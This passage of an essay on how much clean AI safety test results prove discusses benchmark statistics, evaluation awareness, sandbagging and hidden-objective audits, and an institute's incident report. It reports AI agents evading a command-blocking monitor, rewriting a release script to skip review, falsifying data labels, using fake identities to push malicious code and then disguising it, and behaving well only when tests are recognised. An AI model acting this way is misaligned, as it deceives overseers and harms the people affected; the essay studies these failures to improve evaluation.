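- **Scripted scenarios.** Testers write a situation that gives the model a chance to misbehave, and run it many times. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a second model that reviews risky commands has just blocked something the first model tried to do. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did.
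- **Simulated work with tools.** OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past use, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new ending. Another model made up the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's.
- **Automated auditors.** One model probes another, and a third scores the result. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 kinds of behavior. The investigating model can invent the user's messages and rewind a conversation to try another approach.
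- **Expert red teams.** Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and used six test environments.

The simulated coding work is the closest of these methods to a random sample of ordinary use, although OpenAI warns that people outside the company may use the model differently. The others are mostly test-to-fail, so their rates don't carry over to ordinary use.

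### How two system cards word their conclusions

OpenAI also gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted a honeypot, a target outside the assigned task that would give the model an answer to submit. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in none. The card says this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use.

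The simulated coding work shows that the caution is necessary. In one flagged case, a safeguard allowed engineers to release code only from the main, reviewed version. Astra rewrote the release script to exempt the unreviewed code it was working on. A reader who saw only the clean results from the scripted scenarios would not have expected this.

OpenAI expanded its warnings about clean results on September 9, six days after publishing the card. The summary at the top says Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. The gap between 34 and 73 flags supports that comparison, since it is too large to be chance. But a model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still misbehave too often.

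Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", which is easy to read as a statement about the model instead of the tests. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more careful because it lets surprises elsewhere reduce confidence in the tests. It mentions "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

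Developers also draw on experience after release. When Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in 2025, it found none "egregiously misaligned", and added that the models' time in use had already given "some assurance" against major surprises. This reasoning is sound, but the strength of the evidence, like that of any vulnerability record, depends on how hard people were looking for problems.

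### What 520 harmless answers are worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The paper is a July preprint, and Kaur, its only author, works in a security firm's research group. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary. The paper contributes by working out what the mathematics implies for the tests that AI developers actually run.

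Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful help. If a model gives no harmful response to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174, by an exact version of the rule of three. A model with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of passing the test. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

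Apollo found a real example of a rate this low when it tested Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo had used only 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was enough because Sol falsified labels in 36 of them. If Apollo had also given Astra 100 runs, the chance of a clean result would have been about 84%.

To measure the strength of a clean result, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Suppose a developer says that new training has halved the rate of harmful output from p to p/2. After n clean prompts:

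likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the rate is still p by this number gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all. The table assumes that the reader initially gives the two rates equal probability:

| Higher rate (p) | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability that the rate is still p | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
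|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

So an existing benchmark can provide good evidence about common misbehavior but almost none about rare misbehavior, and below some rate no practical benchmark will help. If the limit is 100,000 prompts and a clean result must at least halve the odds, Kaur's boundary is a rate of about one in 72,000.

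Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is rarer than this, because the true rates are largely unknown. Testers can also move a behavior across the boundary by scoring it more strictly. If the judge counts borderline answers as harmful, the event becomes more common, so a test that finds none is more informative.

How much evidence to demand depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a clean result has to cut those odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is one in 100, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

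Kaur also argues, against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At a rate of one in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. But both results count in the model's favor, because a model with that rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and seeing only one also suggests a lower rate. When a failure counts against the model, a clean result outweighs it only if the higher rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375. At one in 10,000, a single failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

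### What counts as one trial

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten from the same template, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a group, they provide roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts. In groups of 25, they provide about as much as 153.

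Developers can also be unclear about what they are counting. Kaur describes Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were more harmful than a refusal. Users receive responses, so they need to know what share were harmful, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate it.

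Trials are easier to overcount in an adaptive campaign, in which a red teamer chooses each message after reading the last reply. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages. A second trial would need a different tester who starts from the beginning and shares no notes with the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favor by counting each message as a trial.

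One trial can still be very informative if the campaign separates unsafe models from safe ones. "Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, so a determined expert may sometimes get harmful output from a safe model too. Kaur gives illustrative figures:

| Campaign succeeds against unsafe models | Campaign succeeds against safe models | Effect of one failed campaign on the odds that the model is unsafe |
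|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divides them by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Reduces them by a third |
| 90% | 90% | None |

The first campaign's failure to find anything provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would if the behavior appeared in one of every 1,000 prompts. Five such failures in a row by the second campaign would provide slightly less evidence.

All three campaigns have the same attack success rate against unsafe models. A 90% success rate therefore does not show that a red team's failed attacks are evidence of safety, because the team may succeed just as often against models with no unusual problem. To interpret a failure, evaluators have to measure the success rate on a positive control, which is a model known to have the problem, and on an acceptable model. The second measurement is harder because someone first has to establish that the model is acceptable. According to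 Kaur, developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on these models.

A benchmark with enough independent prompts can still use the wrong ones. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, as expected of tests meant to represent attacks. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks, so it is unknown whether the benchmarks resemble them.

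### Forecasting behavior that no test has shown

Testers can get more out of a clean result by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving, much as a fuzzer records new paths when nothing crashes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested. The method has four steps:

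1. Estimate, for each test query, the probability that it produces the unwanted behavior. Testers can sample many responses or, for a specific harmful answer, calculate the probability that the model assigns to it.
2. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line to them. The statistics of extreme values suggest that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.
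4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the most dangerous of 10 queries has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behavior, the most dangerous of 100 has a one in 10,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 100 chance. The number of zeros in the odds halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries is one in 10. A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would very probably have reported a clean result.

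Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

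Jones and colleagues also forecast dispositions. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions under each one. Each question had two answers, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere. They selected small test sets in which no system prompt made the model more likely than not to choose that answer, then forecast how often a system prompt would do so in the larger set. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler method.

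A factor of 11 is a large error, but a developer could still use such a forecast to judge whether a problem is likely to appear in the first week or the first decade. The main doubt is whether the trend holds at the scale of real use. The largest simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while real models process billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as the real ones, but attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it does when it has tools and a task. And if hundreds of responses to every query show no sign of the behavior, sampling gives the testers nothing to extrapolate.

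*PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of generating realistic examples of a rare behavior so that developers can study it. It tests methods on behaviors such as profanity and switching languages. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behavior appears and then training a copy of the model on those examples. This baseline is of little use for misconduct so rare that nobody has collected any examples.

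### When the model recognizes the test

Software doesn't usually behave differently because someone is testing it, but an AI model may. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". Over the previous year it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. The problem is at least as serious for dispositions, since a model that recognizes a test of its conduct can pass by behaving well only during the test.

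Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and it lowers the test's detection rate. Suppose a test exposes an unsafe model 90% of the time when the model doesn't recognize the test, and never raises a false alarm. If a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe, a clean result would lower her estimate to 9%. If an unsafe model recognizes the test half the time, and behaves well whenever it does, the detection rate falls to 45% and a clean result would lower her estimate only to 35%. If it recognizes the test 95% of the time, her estimate would fall only to 49%.

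Running more tests of the same kind may not help, because a model that recognizes one may recognize them all by the same cue. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, combining many results adds much less evidence than you would expect from their number. Evaluators will also overestimate their detection rate if their positive control doesn't recognize tests and the real model does.

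Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Given this level of awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

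Awareness was less common in OpenAI's simulated coding work, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original conversations, from several models, was 0.76%. OpenAI also asked a model to tell the simulated endings from the real ones, and the model mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would produce this error 50% of the time, so this one was fairly realistic.

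To check whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better conduct, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring about stated awareness, but the check can't detect awareness that a model leaves out of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so more of Astra's awareness may go unstated.

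Even the awareness of being tested that models put into words is hard to measure consistently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. They found that the choice of model used to produce the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements, enough to change the ranking of the models being tested. Prompts that worked well for revealing one model's awareness could do no better than chance on others. Percentages from different developers are therefore comparable only if the developers used the same method.

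Two of a company's own measures can disagree. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's card for that model, notes that evaluation came up more often in the model's reasoning than in that of recent predecessors, while data from the auditing tool Petri indicated the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### Ten runs on the live internet

A clean result also depends on what the test setting allows a model to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, discovered this by accident. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a routine test of hacking ability in which seven models attacked simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI had left internet access open so the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

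On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests and reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

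The results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2, both in one run |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 |

The 44 clean runs are weak evidence about the other five models. Even if all 44 had come from one model and been independent, the upper bound would be about 7%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

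Several features of the setting made the misconduct more likely. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. In a sealed test environment, the same models could not have contacted a real maintainer, so the runs would not have shown whether they would deceive one.

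The test was also not designed to look for this behavior. The alert came from general security monitoring, so an agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar conduct. Until it finishes, the lack of reported incidents in those tests is not a clean result, because nobody was looking for them.

Before Astra's release, AISI later tested it in a simulated version of the situation with no real network behind it. According to OpenAI's card, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. An evaluator who ran only 100 tests with the clearer instructions would have had about a two-in-three chance of a clean result, but a user who gave the vaguer instructions in the same setting would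 have seen an attack in about one run in eight.

Apollo's data-labeling test shows the same dependence. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate for that prompt. Without the explanation, the rate was 0.17%, more than ten times the bound, so a clean result from even a very large test may not hold for a slightly different prompt.

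The attacks in AISI's simulation are also hard to interpret, because Astra often considered that its environment might be fake and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then acted outside their instructions. When OpenAI published the card, AISI was still testing how much believing its environment is fake affects Astra's behavior.

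## Which testing norms carry over to AI models

Suppose the payroll company adds an assistant, built on a language model, that answers employees' questions about their pay. Testers spend two weeks on it and report no serious findings. Most of what engineers have learned about clean results helps the customer decide what this report is worth, but some of it needs changes and one part largely fails:

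| Norm | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State the scope and limits | Yes | Small changes in the setting can change a model's behavior. |
| Test to fail | With changes | Nearly every model misbehaves sometimes, so one failure proves less. |
| Measure detection with planted flaws | Yes, with doubts about realism | Developers can train a known problem into a copy of the model. |
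| Retest after a change | With changes | Training can alter behavior that nobody meant to change. |
| Use independent testers | With changes | Testers need deep access, and some of the testers are models too. |
| Make graded claims | Yes | An audit can state how well hidden a problem it would catch. |
| Estimate what remains | Mostly not | Tendencies can't be counted like flaws. |

### Scope when nobody can write the specification

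The specification for wage advances takes one sentence: an employee may draw up to the wages she has earned. Nobody can write an equally complete specification for the assistant. For example, a rule against revealing other people's pay doesn't settle whether the assistant may tell a manager the average salary of a team of two.

Developers fill such gaps with examples. People rank alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and training pushes the main model toward answers the reward model scores highly. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) points out that the rankings are incomplete and sometimes confused, and that the reward model may extend them wrongly to new cases. The examples also cannot cover every harmful thing such a general system could do.

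A clean result covers only the behaviors the testers set out to check. Besides the usual limits of the test, their report should give the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, the tools it could use and the number of responses sampled for each prompt.

The scope of a test should also include the systems around the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes AI red teams for concentrating on models and overlooking these systems. A company's AI assistant might refuse 999 of 1,000 requests for a colleague's salary. If the database gave the assistant only the payslips of the person logged in, the thousandth request would fail too, and the company could test that restriction like any other software.

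### When a failure proves less

A penetration tester who opens a colleague's payslip has shown that a flaw exists. One strange answer from a model proves less, because even acceptable models sometimes misbehave. Testers still need to try to make the model fail, but they also have to check whether it fails more often than an acceptable model would.

It can be very hard to tell whether a model is sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it is able to. In a game at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A separate team, which didn't know which models were which, spent up to 160 person-hours sorting them and got one of the five right. It flagged all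 three harmless models and only one of the two sandbaggers. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

The earlier version of Bayes' rule needs a change here because it assumed that a test never reports a flaw that isn't there. Suppose a test flags 90 of every 100 unsafe models and 60 of every 100 acceptable ones. A reader who started with a 50% probability that a model was unsafe should raise it to 60% if the test flags the model and lower it to 20% if the result is clean, so a clean result changes her estimate more than a flag does.

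### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward model and conceal this objective. They then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. That is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a detection rate from about 20% to 99%.

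Collecting more data this way is hard, because people who have learned the answer can't play again and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat the game as often as researchers like. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning, so an auditor who can only chat with a model may do much worse.

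Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations, others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per attempt, which is generous. With chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. With the best tool, which has another model write varied passages for the target to continue, it did so in 58.0%.

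The agent's average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool helped much with the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had the more effective training against confessing. An audit's detection rate therefore depends on how the model was trained, even when the list of behaviors is the same.

As with human testers, different methods had different strengths. An agent that also read transcripts from the auditing tool Petri did slightly worse overall, at 30.9%. But it caught the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone. Chat alone was better at catching a strong concern with animal welfare, with 60 successful attempts compared with 37.

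*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a positive control for a real audit. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and put them and two benign models through a lightweight version of the company's pre-release audit. The researcher who plays a similar role in the real audits had two hours and the help of an auditing agent, which had produced about 2,100 transcripts. He classified all five models correctly.

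The agent's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always caught the sabotage when it scored individual transcripts, but averaging hid this among thousands of conversations in which even the benign models behaved erratically. An average score in a system card could hide a serious problem in the same way. The human auditor caught all three saboteurs, but a sample that small is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%.

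### Whether planted behaviors resemble natural ones

If planted behaviors are easier to find than natural ones, these experiments overstate how much an audit would catch. Some planted behaviors do seem too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models trained on narrow topics with that of the original models while both processed random web text.

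The difference often revealed the topic of a model's training. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words like "culinary". An agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this difference.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as favoring Italian dishes whenever food came up. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the habits appeared about equally often. How easily interpretability tools found a habit still depended heavily on the method. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding them afterward.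 Blending them in is probably closer to how natural habits arise, so the high success rates may overstate how easily tools can find natural habits.

But planting a behavior can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this training can damage a model's other abilities. In one published set of models, chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's, and the written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained these models with a gentler method. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the better one interpretability tool became at revealing its planted rule. Tests on damaged models may therefore make that tool look worse than it is.

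Engineers disagreed in much the same way about whether planted bugs were easier or harder to find than real ones. The best remedy for models is to try the tools on behaviors that nobody planted, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have begun to do. Their method works like this:

1. Write blatant examples of a suspected behavior.
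2. Train a copy of the model on them, but let only a small random share of its adjustable weights change.
3. Compare the result with that of full training. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behavior more easily.
4. Repeat with behaviors or models that serve as controls.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, although Kane and colleagues saw no sign of this with their own test prompts. When they trained the model to make such claims but let only 5% of its weights change, it reached 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that a large search had never found in this model. The method looks promising, but the auditor has to suspect the behavior already, and nobody has compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

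### A car that detected its test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an emissions test, long before anyone worried about AI models recognizing tests. In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared signals such as speed, engine running time, air pressure and steering wheel position with those a test would produce. If the signals matched, the car used its pollution controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back and emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

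The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would only have produced more clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens polluted far more than the limit allowed. A third car, from another manufacturer, mostly met the limit, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation.

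California and federal regulators then ran their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update, which did little good. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval of the next year's diesel models. The US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add unannounced tests under other driving conditions. The European Union began requiring on-road tests.

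AI developers can also make their tests harder to recognize. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised their score for how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well only in obvious tests should have cheated more in the realistic ones. But many of the improved audits were probably still recognizable as tests.

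The equivalent of a road test is monitoring a model in real use, but this may take much longer to expose a problem. Volkswagen's cars polluted too much in ordinary driving, so a few trips were enough, whereas a model might misbehave in one conversation in 100,000. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch on purpose, and investigators could look for it in the code, but a model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and no line of code would contain that behavior.

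### What testers can do with a copy

Models have a great advantage for testers because a developer can copy them and start any number of tests from exactly the same state. A live network changes as people use it, and its defenders remember the last attack. No company would pay for the same penetration test 16 times to measure how good its testers were. The AuditBench experiments included more than 11,000 separate investigations, enough to measure how much each tool helped.

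Testers can also retrain a copy of a model to check for hidden abilities. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance. However, it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

Kane and colleagues tried partial retraining on five models that had learned to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their answers. The models resembled Volkswagen's cars, which polluted more on the road than in emissions tests. Ten kinds of attack could not distinguish the models from five control models that lacked the behavior. Partial retraining distinguished all five from their controls, and the testers didn't need to know what triggered the misbehavior.

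Examining a model's internal workings has been of limited help in testing. In AuditBench, interpretability tools raised the testing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the more effective training against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

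### Repairs that change other behavior

A programmer who adds the missing permission check to the payslip page changes a few lines and can usually work out what else depends on them. The side effects of training a model are harder to work out, because training adjusts weights that the model may use for many other purposes. For example, training on a narrow task can lead to broad misbehavior, an effect called emergent misalignment.

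The training examples can look harmless. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained only on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Such a model could learn to confirm wrong answers too. Spelda and Stritecky cite evidence that fewer than 100 training examples can break a model's safety training, and that even benign examples can weaken it. If the payroll company trains its assistant further on its own help pages, the original developer's clean results no longer describe the model that employees are using.

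Regression suites are still useful, but a clean rerun is weaker evidence for a model than for software. Developers often fix a model by training it on the prompts that the red team found, so passing them may only show that the model has learned those prompts. Testers should therefore keep some prompts of each kind out of the training. They also need to check that the fix hasn't introduced new problems, as Majumdar and colleagues advise. Retesting a model this way can take nearly as much work as the original test.

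### Who tests the model, and with what

The three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012 make as much sense for models as for other software, but much of the testing is still in-house. Anthropic, for example, trained the three saboteurs, audited them and published the result. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the criticisms of in-house red teams. The testers may know too much about what they are testing, rely on the developer's own categories of harm, and be too similar to one another.

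Kennedy and colleagues propose red teaming by the public and describe three exercises from 2024. One enrolled 457 people in the United States, who tried, among other things, to make a meal planner give harmful advice. Another tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Public testers are likely to notice harms that a developer's staff would not think of. But they are poorly placed to find a hidden objective, which may take weeks of work with the training data and the model's internals. The payroll customer would therefore want both public testers and outside specialists who can do that work.

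The testing tools also have to be independent of the model being tested. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and that a model could in the worst case undermine this work and make the next generation less safe. Multics faced a similar problem, since an altered compiler could have kept putting a trap door back into the system. Even without sabotage, an auditing model may share the target's blind spots. An auditing model from another company should help, although models trained on similar text may miss similar things.

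### Grades for audits

A Common Criteria certificate states how capable an attacker the evaluators assumed. A model audit can similarly state how well hidden a problem can be before the audit would miss it. Treutlein and colleagues come close to this. They claim only that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They did not test subtle sabotage, models trained to hide sabotage, or sabotaging models that recognize when they are being tested.

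The payroll company could make a graded claim by training copies of its assistant to reveal salaries and having auditors look for the problem. Its report might then read:

> Auditors caught nine of the ten copies that revealed salaries to anyone who asked, five of the ten that did so only when the user claimed to work in payroll, and one of the ten that had also learned to behave well during tests. They found no such behavior in the assistant we are releasing.

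This would be much more useful to the customer than "no serious findings", because she would know that the audit is good evidence that the assistant isn't careless but almost no evidence that it isn't deceptive.

Developers can use such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Kaur points out that a safety case must combine several kinds of evidence, whereas a likelihood ratio measures the weight of only one. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests don't share a weakness, such as a cue that lets the model recognize them all as tests. A good safety case would also list the changes that would invalidate it, such as further training or access to a new tool.

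### Why nobody can count what is left

Estimates of remaining flaws work less well for models. Seeding formulas and capture-recapture need distinct flaws, and testers must be able to tell when two of them have found the same one. A model's tendencies are harder to separate. One AuditBench model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Agents read summaries that described this directly but mistook it for sycophancy. If one auditor reports flattery and another reports excessive agreement, they may have found one problem or two, and the estimated total depends on which.

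Repairing a model makes a behavior less common, often without eliminating it, whereas fixing a software bug removes one flaw from the total. Developers can still estimate how often a specific behavior appears in a particular kind of use, and put an upper bound on the rate if they never see it. The best guide to whether testing would find behaviors that nobody has thought of is how often auditors find planted ones without knowing what to look for.

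### The case against safety guarantees

Spelda and Stritecky argue that safety training and red teaming cannot provide dependable guarantees, however many times a developer repeats them. They start from the familiar point that nobody can test every path through a program, so any claim about its overall reliability depends on an assumption about the untested paths. They think the problem is worse for models, because people keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and a deceptive model could pass every test before release and misbehave afterward. They also think companies use announcements about safety research to manage public unease about the lack of guarantees.

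Tests can't guarantee that an AI model is safe. They can't cover every path through payroll software either, but a customer can still learn a lot from a good test of it. Developers can also partly check the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones, by sampling from real use and by measuring how many deliberately planted behaviors their auditors find.

The argument about deceptive models is harder to answer because the planted saboteurs were not built to recognize tests. Treutlein and colleagues suggest building some that can, which would at least show how much an audit's detection rate falls when the model detects that it is being tested.
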